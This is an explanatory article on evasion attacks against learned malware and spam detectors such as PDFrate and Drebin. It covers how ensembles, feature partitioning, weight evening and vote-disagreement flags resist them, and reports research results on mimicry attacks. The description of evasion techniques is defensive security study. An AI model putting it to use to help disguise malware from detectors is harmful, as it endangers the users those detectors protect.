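# Ensembles and feature partitioning as defences against evasion of malware classifiers, with and without query access

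## How does a learned malware detector work, and what must an attacker do to evade it?

Malware is software written to do harm, such as spying on a computer's user or running up charges on a phone. A malware detector is a program that inspects a file and decides whether it is malicious or benign. Older detectors compare files with signatures, which are patterns that analysts have extracted from known malware. Signatures work well against known malware but badly against anything new, so many detectors now also use machine learning. Their developers collect thousands of malicious and benign files, and a learning algorithm derives from them a rule, called a classifier, for sorting files that nobody has examined yet.

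Malware authors respond with evasion attacks, in which they change a malicious file until the classifier labels it benign. One family of defences replaces the single classifier with an ensemble of several classifiers, called members, and combines their outputs. Each member is trained on a different part of the training data or on different properties of the file. Defenders hope that a change that makes one member misclassify the file will leave most of the others unaffected. Whether it does depends on how the defender builds the ensemble, and a good deal on whether the attacker can submit files to the detector and see its outputs.

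### From a file to a verdict

Learning algorithms work on numbers, so a detector first turns each file into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Each number is a feature, which records one property of the file. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) writes this step as a function φ that maps a file z to its vector x = φ(z). Two detectors that researchers have studied and attacked at length, one for PDF documents and one for Android apps, show how different φ can be.

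The PDF detector is PDFrate, which Smutz and Stavrou (2012) describe in *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features*. It uses 202 features of a document's metadata and structure. The program searches the raw file for text patterns and computes values such as the number of font markers, the number of JavaScript markers, the length of the field that names the producing software, and the total number of pixels in all the images. It doesn't parse the document properly, because malicious PDFs are often malformed and break ordinary parsers. Smutz and Stavrou accepted some inaccurate values so that the program could handle such files. They also avoided features tied to a particular vulnerability, which would help against old attacks but do little against new ones.

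PDFrate passes the 202 numbers to a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree checks one feature at a time, such as whether the file has more than a certain number of font markers, and the result of each check determines the next one until the tree reaches a verdict. PDFrate's score is the share of trees that vote malicious. PDFrate opened as a public website in September 2012 (*Announcing PDFrate Public Service*, 2012). Anyone could upload a file there and, according to Smutz and Stavrou's *When a Tree Falls* (2016), get back the score rather than only a verdict.

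The Android detector is *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014), designed to run on the phone itself. It collects eight sets of text strings from an app. Four come from the manifest, the file in which every Android app declares what it contains and what it wants access to. These sets cover hardware components, requested permissions, the names of the app's parts, and the system messages it listens for. The other four come from the program code and cover calls to protected functions of the operating system, the permissions the app actually uses, calls that often appear in malware, and network addresses. Each distinct string across the collection of apps is one feature, with the value 1 if an app contains it and 0 if not. That made about 545,000 features, nearly all 0 for any given app.

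Drebin's classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM), an algorithm that looks for the flat boundary separating malicious from benign training examples with the widest margin. Training produces one weight w for each feature s, and the score of an app x is simply the sum of the weights of the features it contains:

f(x) = Σ w(s), over all features s in x

Drebin flags the app if f(x) exceeds a number t, the detection threshold. PDFrate has a threshold too, on the share of votes.

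Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold, and raising it reduces false alarms but misses more malware. Smutz and Stavrou tested PDFrate on 100,000 documents, most of them from about six days of traffic on a university network. With the threshold at half the votes, it caught all 297 malicious documents but also flagged 243 benign ones, so nearly half of its alarms were false. At 80% of the votes, it raised only 21 false alarms but missed 20 malicious documents. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that a detector flags. Arp and colleagues report that Drebin detected 94% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, in tests on 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps. They considered 1% acceptable for a phone owner with a few dozen apps. At the same rate, an app market that scans 100,000 benign apps would get 1,000 false alarms.

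A lower threshold forces the attacker to push the score further down, but it also produces more false alarms. It is therefore hard to compare two detectors' resistance to evasion if their false positive rates differ.

### Adding, removing and keeping the file alive

Researchers measure evasion in two main ways. The evasion rate is the share of attacked malicious samples that the detector calls benign. It needs a baseline, because a detector that misses 6% of malware before anyone attacks it will seem to suffer some evasion from an attacker who does nothing. The hardness of evasion is the fewest feature changes that flip the label of a given sample from malicious to benign:

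H(x) = the smallest number of entries in which x′ differs from x, over all vectors x′ that the attacker can reach and the detector calls benign

The hardness of evasion depends heavily on which changes the attacker can make, as a small calculation with Drebin's own numbers shows. Arp and colleagues list the five features that counted most against FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. Their average weights are 1.12 for a call that sends a message, 0.84 for the permission to send messages, 0.57 for telephone hardware, 0.52 for a second sending call and 0.50 for the permission to read the phone's state. An app with only these five features scores 3.55. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 2. Deleting the two heaviest features lowers the score to 1.59, so the hardness of evasion is two. But the app is useless to its author if it can't send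 messages. If the author can only add features, and the best available weigh −0.4 each (also an invented figure), it takes four additions to reach 1.95, which doubles the hardness for the same app and detector.

An attacker can usually add features to malware more easily than remove them, because malware needs certain calls and permissions to work, while added material that never runs does not affect it. Pierazzi and colleagues give calls to the operating system as an example of features that an attacker may add but not remove, and Arp and colleagues acknowledged from the start that an attacker might lower Drebin's score for a malicious app by adding benign features to it. Some features are easy to remove, however. Smutz and Stavrou noted in 2012 that JavaScript is hard for a malicious PDF to do without, since it is often the most practical way to trigger the exploit, but that the field naming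 the software that produced the file is trivial to fake or delete. Encrypting program code can also hide a feature from any detector that reads files without running them, which has the same effect as removing it.

An attacker must also turn the chosen feature vector back into a file, but φ cannot simply be inverted, because many files share a vector and many vectors correspond to no file. PDFrate's features also depend on one another. Adding objects to a document changes its size, and with it the ratio of pages to size and the relative position of everything else. Smutz and Stavrou noted in 2016 that attackers who had computed an ideal vector for evading PDFrate could not build a PDF that matched it exactly. The resulting PDF fell somewhere between the original document and the benign one they were imitating.

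Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned part of such a change its side-effect features, η. The attacker aims for x + δ but gets x + δ + η, where η may move the score in either direction and, for software, is usually impossible to calculate in advance. They also say that in a real attack, the attacker must be able to make the changes automatically, the program must still behave as before, the result must look plausible to a human analyst, and the changes must survive routine processing such as the removal of dead code. Many published attacks don't meet these requirements. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) found that Android apps altered by earlier methods often failed to build or lost their original behaviour. Earlier evaluations had missed this damage because most checked little more than whether the app installed and started.

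Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the file can exist only if an attack on the feature vector exists under the matching constraints, but an attack on the vector does not guarantee one on the file. An experiment that edits only vectors therefore tends to overstate what attackers can do with real files. In their own 2012 test of PDFrate, for example, Smutz and Stavrou overwrote feature values without changing the documents, and acknowledged that some of the resulting combinations might be illogical. The theorem also implies that a detector that withstands every permitted change to the vector withstands every real file those changes could describe. This guarantee covers only the permitted changes, so a result that assumes attackers can only add features does not apply to a malware author who has found a way to hide a call.

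### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker can ask

Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attacker's knowledge with four items: the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters (Drebin's weights, or the tests in PDFrate's trees). An attacker who knows all four can mount a white-box attack. Pierazzi and colleagues assume such an attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

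Most attackers will have less than this, so they collect their own files, pick a plausible algorithm, and train a surrogate model to imitate the target. A transfer attack evades the surrogate and relies on the target making the same mistake. Attackers most need to know what kind of features the target uses, because otherwise they have little idea what to change. They may hardly need its exact parameters. Smutz and Stavrou (2016) report that a replica of PDFrate with the same features, training data and algorithm gave nearly the same scores as the original, although the random choices inside a forest differ from one training run to the next.

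An attacker's query access is separate from their knowledge of the detector. Someone may know nothing about a detector's internals and still send it a thousand files, or may own a copy of its training data and never get an answer from it. The detector may return nothing to the attacker, a label alone, or a score. A score reveals much more than a label. If a change lowers PDFrate's vote share from 97% to 93%, an attacker who sees the score learns that the change helped, but one who sees only the label gets "malicious" both times. Attackers can use labels or scores to train a surrogate or to guide the search directly.

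Combining the two axes gives the attacker types below. "Black-box" here means that the attacker knows at most what kind of features the detector uses, and "grey-box" means that the attacker has the feature set and the training data but not the parameters. Papers use these terms differently. For example, *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) gives both attackers label-only queries by default.

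| Attacker | Knowledge | Query access | Usual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, no queries | Kind of features at most | None | Transfer attack from a surrogate trained on the attacker's own files |
| Grey-box, no queries | Features and training data, sometimes the algorithm | None | Transfer attack from a close replica |
| Black-box, label only | Kind of features at most | Label | Surrogate trained on the answers, or a search guided by labels |
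| Black-box, score | Kind of features at most | Score | Search guided by the score |
| Grey-box with queries | Features and training data, sometimes the algorithm | Label or score | Any of the above, with better-chosen changes |
| White-box | All four items | Unnecessary, since the attacker can run a copy | Direct calculation on the model |

Which of these is realistic depends on where the detector runs. A desktop antivirus program is the most exposed. An attacker can install the same product, test as many files as they like and see the label for each, probably without anyone noticing unless the program reports back to its maker. The model may also be stored on the attacker's disk, where a skilled attacker could extract it and move to the bottom row of the table. Drebin has this weakness by design, because every phone receives the full set of weights in a file of about 280 kilobytes.

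With a cloud scanner, the parameters stay on the operator's server, so a white-box attack is unlikely unless the model leaks or the attacker builds a very good replica. Queries are harder to rule out, since the service may exist to accept files from strangers. The operator decides whether to return a label or a score, and can count, limit and log the requests. The PDFrate website returned scores, its features and algorithm were published, and the list of training files for one of its classifiers was public, so its attackers belonged in the grey-box row with score access.

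A mail filter comes closest to denying the attacker query access. The sender of a malicious attachment is not normally told whether the filter delivered or quarantined it, so a transfer attack is the natural choice. However, an attacker can get slow, label-only access by opening a mailbox with the same provider and sending attachments to it. A filter that anyone can buy is about as exposed as desktop antivirus.

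### How to build an ensemble

An ensemble can outperform a single classifier only if its members make different mistakes. The usual way to make the members differ is to vary what each one learns from.

Data bagging trains each ensemble member on n files drawn at random with replacement from a training set of n files, so some files appear more than once and others not at all. On average, each member's sample contains about 63% of the distinct files. Feature bagging, also called the random subspace method, trains each member on a random subset of the features, and these subsets may overlap. Feature partitioning divides the features into non-overlapping blocks and trains one member on each.

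Suppose a defender wants to build a ten-member ensemble from PDFrate's 202 features. Partitioning them gives eight members 20 features each and two members 21, so changing one feature changes the input of exactly one member. If each member instead draws half the features at random, the same change reaches five members on average, and sometimes two or eight, but each member has 101 features to use instead of about 20. How much accuracy a member loses under partitioning depends on how redundant the features are, and PDFrate's are very redundant. When Smutz and Stavrou removed the six most important features, the classification error rose only from 0.14% to 0.29%.

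The ensemble then combines its members' outputs, either by taking a majority vote on their labels or by averaging their scores. These methods can give different answers. Suppose a score above 0.5 means malicious, and three members give a file scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05. Voting labels the file malicious by two to one, but the average is 0.38, which is benign. An attacker who can drive one member's score very low therefore gains more against averaging. If the scores are instead 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, the vote is benign but the average is 0.62, so an attacker who has pushed two members just below 0.5 evades only the voting ensemble.

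A random forest combines data bagging with a variant of feature bagging. Each of PDFrate's 1,000 trees is trained on its own random sample of the training documents. At every branching point, the algorithm also draws 43 of the 202 features at random and picks the best test that uses one of them. The usual number would be about 14, the square root of 202, but Smutz and Stavrou found that three times as many worked better. Because the draw is repeated at each branching point, the trees are less separate than the name "feature bagging" suggests. A given feature has a 79% chance of missing any one draw, but only about a 1% chance of missing twenty in a row. Nearly every feature is therefore available at some point to a tree with twenty branching points, although the tree can use at most twenty of them. A partition, by contrast, would reliably keep some features out of each tree. Drebin uses a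 single SVM, so it is not an ensemble. PDFrate was an ensemble from the beginning, but several research groups still evaded it.

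## Why should dividing the features make a detector harder to evade?

Engineers first combined classifiers to make fewer mistakes, with no attacker in mind. *Partitioned Logistic Regression for Spam Filtering* (2008), for example, proposes partitioning an email's features to improve accuracy. The belief that ensembles are also harder to evade began as an intuition that fooling several classifiers ought to take more work than fooling one. In *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) found no clear theory or evidence for this belief in earlier work. They also cited a result against it, which showed that identity checks combining several body measurements, such as a face and a fingerprint, can fail when an impostor fakes only one of them.

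There is a more careful argument, which concerns how much of a detector's score depends on each feature.

### Spreading the weight

*Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning* (Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum, 2005) describes the underlying problem in the context of language processing. A few highly indicative features can dominate training and leave the weights of many weaker features too small. The classifier then does badly on new data in which the strong features are noisy or missing. The paper's remedy is feature bagging. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) also warns against giving too much weight to any single feature.

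In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) applied the idea to spammers, who remove strong features on purpose. They considered linear classifiers with binary features, such as whether a word appears in an email. Training gives the largest weights to the features that best separate spam from legitimate mail, and a spammer can often guess these features. Kolcz and Teo therefore suggested keeping the weights as even as possible, so that the spammer has to change more features.

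Suppose a linear detector has six features and flags any file that scores 2.5 or more. If the weights are 4, 1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a malicious sample with all six features scores 6, and removing the first feature lowers the score to 2, which evades the detector. If all six weights are 1, the sample still scores 6, but removing three features only lowers the score to 3, so the attacker has to remove a fourth.

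Even weights can make the detector less accurate if the first feature really is much better evidence than the others, because they give that feature too little weight. A benign file that happens to have three of the weaker features scores at most 1.7 with the first set of weights but 3 with the second, so the even detector raises a false alarm. Malware that has only the strong feature scores 4 with the first set and 1 with the second, so the even detector misses it.

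The even detector's advantage is also almost entirely against attackers who know the weights. Attackers who remove features in random order evade the uneven detector once they remove the heavy feature, which takes 3.5 removals on average. Evading the even detector always takes four.

### Measuring evenness

Kolcz and Teo measured how concentrated the weights are with F(k), the share of the total absolute weight that the k largest weights hold:

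F(k) = (|w₁| + … + |wₖ|) / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), with the n weights sorted from largest to smallest in absolute value

Biggio and colleagues turned this into a single number, the weight evenness E:

E = 2/(n − 1) × [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))]

E is 0 when one feature has all the weight and 1 when all the weights are equal. For the uneven detector above, F(1) is 4/6, or 0.67, and F(2) is 5/6, or 0.83. The six values of F add up to 5.33, so E = 2/5 × (6 − 5.33) = 0.27. For the even detector they add up to 3.5, so E is 1.

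### Why averaging linear members gives one linear classifier

One of Kolcz and Teo's methods was to train several linear classifiers on random subsets of the features and average their scores. This is feature bagging with linear members. If member j gives feature i the weight wᵢʲ (or 0 if it never saw that feature), the average score of L members is

g(x) = (1/L) Σⱼ (w₀ʲ + Σᵢ wᵢʲ xᵢ) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, where wᵢ = (1/L) Σⱼ wᵢʲ

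and w₀ is the average of the members' constant terms. The result is a single linear classifier whose weights are the members' average weights. It costs no more to run than one member, but the attacker also faces only one set of weights. There is no need to fool the members one by one, or even a majority of them, as long as the total score falls far enough.

Any gain in security must therefore come from more even averaged weights. Kolcz and Teo expected the weights to even out because some members would be trained without the strongest features and would have to learn from the weaker ones. In the six-feature example, suppose for simplicity that half the members are trained on all the features and learn the uneven weights, while the other half are trained on only the five weaker features and give each a weight of 1.2. The averaged weights are 2, 1.1, 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.65. Evasion now takes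 three removals, up from one, and E rises from 0.27 to 0.73.

A defender could also spread the weight evenly without an ensemble. Globerson and Roweis noted that a common way to do this is regularisation, which adds a penalty on the weights during training. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) reports that a well-chosen penalty can make a linear classifier much more secure, but that the right one depends on the kind of attack.

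### Do ensembles really have more even weights?

Kolcz and Teo supported their expectation with intuition and some experiments. Biggio and colleagues tested it more widely, first in *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (2010) and then in a longer article that year. They also tested data bagging, because leaving out some training examples might reduce the weight of the strongest features too.

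The longer article uses the TREC 2007 collection of 75,419 real emails, about two thirds of them spam. In the first task, the features were 20,000 words. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs and logistic regression, which also produces one weight per feature, on 20,000 emails and tested them on the next 20,000. The second task used SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter that runs yes-or-no tests on an email and adds up the weights of those that come out positive. The features were the outcomes of 549 tests. The ensembles had 5, 10 or 20 members. Each member used 30%, 50% or 80% of the features under feature bagging, and a random sample 30%, 50% or 100% as large as the training set under data bagging.

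The experiments simulated three attackers, each of whom could add or remove a limited number of features. The strongest knew every feature's weight and changed the features with the largest weights first. The second used a partly scrambled ranking of the features, and the third changed features in random order. The attackers changed only feature vectors, so the experiments did not test whether a spammer could write the resulting emails.

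The table gives the range of E across the ensembles, and the effect on robustness against the attacker who knew every weight.

| Task and algorithm | E, single classifier | E, feature bagging | E, data bagging | Robustness compared with the single classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, logistic regression | 0.309 | 0.258–0.342 | 0.330–0.346 | Feature bagging slightly better, except with 5 members; data bagging better |
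| Words, SVM | 0.233 | 0.192–0.251 | 0.252–0.274 | Feature bagging no better; data bagging better |
| SpamAssassin tests, logistic regression | 0.200 | 0.213–0.287 | 0.190–0.206 | Feature bagging almost always better; data bagging about the same |
| SpamAssassin tests, SVM | 0.147 | 0.177–0.434 | 0.126–0.162 | Feature bagging almost always better; data bagging about the same |

Neither method worked everywhere, which Biggio and colleagues attribute to how concentrated the weights were initially. Nine of the SpamAssassin tests report the output of a built-in text classifier and separate spam from legitimate mail far better than the rest. Under feature bagging, some members receive few or none of these nine and must use other tests, whereas under data bagging every member receives all nine and gives them large weights again. In the word task, no small group of features dominated, and data bagging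 did slightly better.

Detectors with more even weights were usually more robust, but the SVM trained on words is an exception. With 20 members, feature bagging raised its E as high as 0.251, yet no feature-bagging ensemble was harder to evade than the single SVM. One possible reason is that E summarises all 20,000 weights, while an attack that changes 20 words depends on only the heaviest few that apply to the email. Detectors with the same E can still differ a lot in those few weights.

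Biggio and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the detection curve for false positive rates from 0 to 10%. Dividing that area by 0.1 gives the average detection rate over the range. For words, the ensembles averaged more than 99%, matching or slightly beating the single classifiers. Evenness reduced accuracy more on the SpamAssassin tests, where the SVM ensemble with the highest E detected 96.8% of spam on average, against 98.3% for the single SVM.

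SpamAssassin's developers had already made a similar trade by hand. They adjust the weights a learning algorithm produces because they don't consider them reliable enough. Their default weights had an E of 0.601, higher than that of any classifier in the experiments, and an average detection rate of 97.4%. Against the attacker who knew the weights, the defaults were much more robust than the single classifiers, although feature bagging caught up when the attacker made many changes. Against random changes, the single classifiers were more robust than the defaults.

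The attacker's knowledge mattered far more than whether the detector was an ensemble. With logistic regression on words, for both the single classifier and the ensembles, an attacker who knew the weights needed fewer than 20 changes to lower the average detection rate to 80%. An attacker using the partly scrambled ranking needed more than 60 changes, and one making changes in random order needed more than 400. Hiding information from the attacker could therefore help, and in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (2008), Biggio and colleagues had already proposed doing this by randomising the decision. But later work found that an ensemble can be easier to imitate than a single classifier, which would help an attacker recover the hidden information.

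### Members that the attacker must fool one by one

The intuition that several classifiers are harder to fool than one is more convincing if the detector doesn't average its members' scores. In two earlier studies, Biggio and colleagues partitioned the features among linear classifiers and combined their labels with a logical OR, so the detector flags a file if any member does. They chose this rule because it was simple and because averaging would have produced another linear classifier.

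Suppose every weight is 1 and a malicious file has 12 features. To evade a single detector that flags files with six or more of them, the attacker has to remove seven. Suppose instead that the features are split into three blocks of four, and each block has a member that flags files with two or more of its features. Under the OR rule, which flags a file if any member does, the attacker has to remove three features from every block, or nine in all. Under a majority vote, the attacker only has to fool two of the three members, which takes six removals, fewer than for the single detector. The OR rule makes evasion harder here, but it also flags any benign file that has two features from the same block.

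Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009), in *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks*, first analysed feature partitioning for 300 independent features with equal weights. The ensembles were harder to evade than the single classifier but less accurate without an attack. Biggio et al. then tested the method on the SpamAssassin features with members that had unequal weights, and measured the average hardness of evasion over the spam emails.

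| Detector | False positive rate | Missed spam, no attack | Average feature changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single linear classifier | 0.61% | 3.63% | 1.37 |
| OR of 3 members | 0.62% | 5.20% | 3.01 |
| OR of 10 members | 0.97% | 5.69% | 3.25 |

The three-member ensemble is easier to compare fairly with the single classifier because their false positive rates are almost the same. It more than doubled the number of changes needed for evasion, although it missed more spam before any attack. Using ten members added little and produced more false positives. In a related experiment in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009) let the attacker turn off one feature per email. The single classifier then missed about 70% of spam, while the ensembles missed between 35% and 45%.

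In the ensembles behind both results, the built-in text classifier was a separate member, whereas the single classifier received the text classifier's output as ordinary features. Some of the gain may therefore have come from keeping that one strong signal separate rather than from randomly dividing the other features.

### When the assumptions fail

All of these counts treat every feature change as equally hard. Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that this may be untrue in practice. Among their own features, for example, turning off a SpamAssassin test that reports the text classifier's output may mean rewriting much of the email, while another test may look only for a malformed header.

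*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes a cost function that allows for such differences. Each feature i has its own cost aᵢ, and the attacker's total cost is the sum of aᵢ|xᵢ′ − xᵢ| over all the features. In the six-feature detector, suppose removing the strong feature costs 20 because the malware barely works without it, and removing each of the others costs 1. With the uneven weights, the attacker has to remove the strong feature, at a cost of 20, because it alone scores 4. With the even weights, the attacker can keep it and remove four of the others at a total cost of 4, so spreading the weight cuts the cost of evasion to a fifth. The defender should instead spread the weight per unit of cost evenly, which requires knowing the costs.

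Feature bagging takes no account of how hard each feature is for an attacker to change, and this matters a good deal for malware. With PDFrate's features, bagging could easily move weight from JavaScript, which malicious PDFs can hardly do without, to the easily faked name of the producing software.

Attackers can also evade a detector with less effort by substituting one feature for another. For example, a spammer can write "cash" for "money" or swap two letters in "clearance". *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) simulated such substitutions on the Enron email collection and found that they made evasion much easier, especially when each word had many substitutes. The simplest remedy it proposed was to merge interchangeable features into one. It also found that a classifier under attack generally needs more features than one that nobody attacks,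 which is a reason to avoid very fine partitions, where each member of the ensemble has only a few.

The argument also assumes that the attacker has to change features one at a time. If four of the six features in the example describe the same embedded script, deleting the script removes all four and evades the even detector in a single edit. With a partition, changing one feature affects only one member, but an edit to a file, such as adding objects to a PDF, may change features in several blocks at once. A defender can limit this by putting features that change together into the same block, although one edit may then fool that block's member. Biggio and colleagues suggested choosing blocks by the kind of feature, but divided the features at random in their experiments. An edit's unintended changes to other features can also hinder the attacker.

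Members with different features may still learn the same signal. Suppose a change to a file has a 30% chance of fooling each of three members. If their mistakes are independent, the change has a 2.7% chance (0.3³) of fooling all three and a 21.6% chance of fooling at least two. If the members always fail together, both chances are 30%, so the three members are no harder to fool than one.

The SpamAssassin features were favourable in this respect, since Biggio and colleagues found that the correlations between them averaged close to zero, with a maximum of about 0.33 among spam emails. PDFrate's features are much more redundant, which helps to keep the classifiers in a partition accurate but also makes them more likely to have learned the same thing. An attacker who makes a malicious document resemble a benign one may then fool them all together.

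## Can disagreement between members expose an evasion attempt?

If an attacker fools only some of an ensemble's members, their votes will be split. A majority vote doesn't record how close the split was, so a file that 49% of the members classify as malicious gets the same verdict as one that none of them do. In *When a Tree Falls*, Smutz and Stavrou proposed that a detector should give a third answer, uncertain, when its members disagree too much. They wanted to tell the operator which verdicts not to trust, as the detector gives them and without the files' true labels, and didn't expect to prevent every evasion.

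### Measuring agreement

Smutz and Stavrou calculate the mutual agreement A of an ensemble on a given file as

A = 2|v − 0.5|

where v is the share of members that vote malicious. A is 1 if the vote is unanimous and 0 if it is evenly split. Smutz and Stavrou (2015), in *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*, also describe A as the share of votes left after opposing votes cancel out. If 80% of the members vote malicious and 20% vote benign, the 20% cancel another 20%, and the remaining 60% make A equal to 0.6.

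The operator sets a minimum for A, and the detector labels any file below it uncertain. Smutz and Stavrou mostly used a minimum of 0.5. With that setting, the detector calls a file benign if at most 25% of the members vote malicious, malicious if at least 75% do, and uncertain otherwise. To get a benign verdict from PDFrate's 1,000 trees, an attacker needs at least 750 of them to vote benign, rather than the 501 needed under a majority vote.

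Since A depends only on v, the rule is equivalent to setting two thresholds on the ensemble's score instead of one. An operator who investigates every uncertain file as well as every malicious one has effectively lowered PDFrate's detection threshold from 50% to 25%. This is worthwhile only if many attacks but few ordinary files score in the middle range.

### Why members disagree about unfamiliar files

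Smutz and Stavrou expect this because members that agree on familiar files can disagree on files unlike any in their training data. Suppose every malicious PDF in the training data has JavaScript, few fonts and no author name, and every benign one has no JavaScript, many fonts and an author name. Three members, each trained on a different one of these features, will agree on all the training documents and on anything similar. An attacker then adds fonts and an author name to a malicious PDF but keeps the JavaScript, a combination found in no training document. The member trained on JavaScript votes malicious and the other two vote benign, so v and A are both 0.33 and the outcome is uncertain.

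In a conference talk on the method, Smutz and Stavrou attributed the disagreement to "extrapolation noise". Near the training data, all the members have similar examples to go by, but further away each one extrapolates differently from its own sample of files and features. To check this, they compared the first 25 trees of one PDFrate forest across nine kinds of attack. Most of these trees were better than the forest's average on some attacks, worse on others and about average on the rest. No tree was consistently strong or weak, so an operator couldn't keep only the good ones.

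A single classifier's score doesn't give the same warning. Smutz and Stavrou trained an SVM on PDFrate's features and tested it on documents that an attack had optimised against an SVM. Their SVM gave these documents an average probability of 8.9% of being malicious, which looks like a confident benign verdict.

Disagreement can expose an attacker who has imitated benign files in some respects but not in others. But if the attacker in the example also hides the JavaScript, all three members wrongly agree that the file is benign. Smutz and Stavrou call this strong mimicry and say their method cannot detect it.

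### The cost on ordinary files

The PDFrate website offered two main classifiers that used the same features and algorithm. The Contagio classifier was trained on 10,000 documents from a public list, and the University classifier was trained on more than 100,000 documents that its developers did not disclose. Smutz and Stavrou ran both on 100,000 documents from a network monitor, 273 of them malicious.

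The University classifier labelled 455 of the 99,727 benign documents (0.456%) uncertain and another 55 malicious. It labelled all 273 malicious documents correctly. A majority vote would have raised 150 false alarms, so an operator who investigates everything above 25% must check 510 benign documents instead of 150. The Contagio classifier was uncertain about 1.6% of the benign documents and 19 of the malicious ones.

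Uncertain files are also useful for retraining. From a separate set of 10,000 documents, Smutz and Stavrou took the 200 that the Contagio classifier had scored above 25%, labelled them correctly and added them to its training data. The share of benign documents in the main test that received a benign verdict rose from 98.3% to 99.8%, about as much as when they added all 10,000. After retraining with the 200, fourteen malicious documents fell just below half the votes but were still classed as uncertain.

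The 2015 report includes a harder test on ordinary files, using 6,000 malicious and 6,000 benign PDFs uploaded over a year to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. The University classifier marked 3.68% of them as uncertain. Under a majority vote, it would have missed 215 malicious files. It marked 120 of these as uncertain but still classified the other 95 as benign. So even without an attack aimed at PDFrate, at least three quarters of the trees voted benign on over two fifths of the missed malware.

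### Attacks that imitate benign documents

For deliberate attacks, Smutz and Stavrou used Mimicus, a program from Šrndić and Laskov's (2014) case study of PDFrate, *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*. Mimicus compares a malicious document with several benign ones and computes candidate changes that would make its features resemble theirs. It scores the candidates with a local replica of PDFrate and selects the one with the lowest score. It then adds decoy markers, which PDFrate's text search counts but an ordinary PDF reader ignores.

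Every version of the attack uses knowledge of PDFrate's features. Mimicus trains the replica on other documents if the attacker doesn't know the training data, and uses an SVM in place of a random forest if the attacker doesn't know the algorithm. Even an attacker who knows the features, training data and algorithm lacks the trained parameters and has to rely on the replica.

Mimicus has a second method, GD-KDE, which works directly on the SVM replica. Gradient descent (GD) repeatedly finds and makes the small feature changes that lower the score most. Kernel density estimation (KDE) steers the result towards regions where benign documents are common.

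Smutz and Stavrou generated 100 documents for each attack and submitted them to the PDFrate website. The table gives the Contagio classifier's results, and the majority-vote column counts every document with less than half the votes as evading detection.

| What the attacker knows | Method | Benign under a majority vote | Benign with the uncertain outcome | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Imitation | 72 | 2 | 96 |
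| Features and algorithm | Imitation | 85 | 7 | 93 |
| Features and training data | Imitation | 74 | 10 | 90 |
| Features, training data and algorithm | Imitation | 95 | 33 | 67 |
| Features | GD-KDE | 99 | 7 | 93 |
| Features and training data | GD-KDE | 99 | 4 | 95 |

With a majority vote, PDFrate's forest failed against most of these attacks. The uncertain outcome reduced successful evasions to 10 or fewer out of 100, except when the attacker knew the features, the training data and the algorithm. Hiding the training data from that attacker cut the evasions from 33 to 7. The samples are small, so 7 evasions out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. All the original malicious documents came from the Contagio training set, which may have helped the Contagio classifier recognise the altered versions.

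Smutz and Stavrou also ran the best-informed attacker's documents through the University classifier. That attacker had the wrong training data for this target, and the classifier labelled 7 of the 100 documents benign. The next table shows the results for the same documents, and for the benign documents from the network monitor, at different minimums for A.

| Minimum agreement | Uncertain range of votes | Benign documents uncertain | Benign documents called malicious | Attacks called benign, out of 100 |
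|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0% | 0.150% | 84 |
| 0.2 | 40–60% | 0.147% | 0.103% | 31 |
| 0.3 | 35–65% | 0.256% | 0.083% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 25–75% | 0.456% | 0.055% | 7 |
| 0.7 | 15–85% | 0.825% | 0.029% | 6 |
| 0.8 | 10–90% | 1.27% | 0.026% | 0 |
| 1 | Anything short of unanimity | 46.4% | 0% | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first small widening of the range, because most of the attack documents scored only a little below half. Raising the minimum from 0.5 to 0.8 caught the last seven attack documents but nearly tripled the number of uncertain benign documents. These figures describe one set of attack documents. If an attacker produced documents with lower scores, the operator would need a wider range for the same protection, and the number of uncertain benign documents rises steeply at the widest ranges.

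### Attacks that hide the malicious part

Smutz and Stavrou also tested three attacks by Maiorca and colleagues, who called their approach reverse mimicry. Each attack adds malicious content to a benign PDF while changing as little of its structure as possible. The content is a malicious program, a piece of JavaScript or a complete malicious PDF. Smutz and Stavrou again used 100 documents of each kind.

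| Hidden content | Contagio: benign | Contagio: uncertain | University: benign | University: uncertain | University: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 77 | 23 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| JavaScript | 30 | 70 | 0 | 77 | 23 |
| Complete PDF | 93 | 7 | 81 | 19 | 0 |

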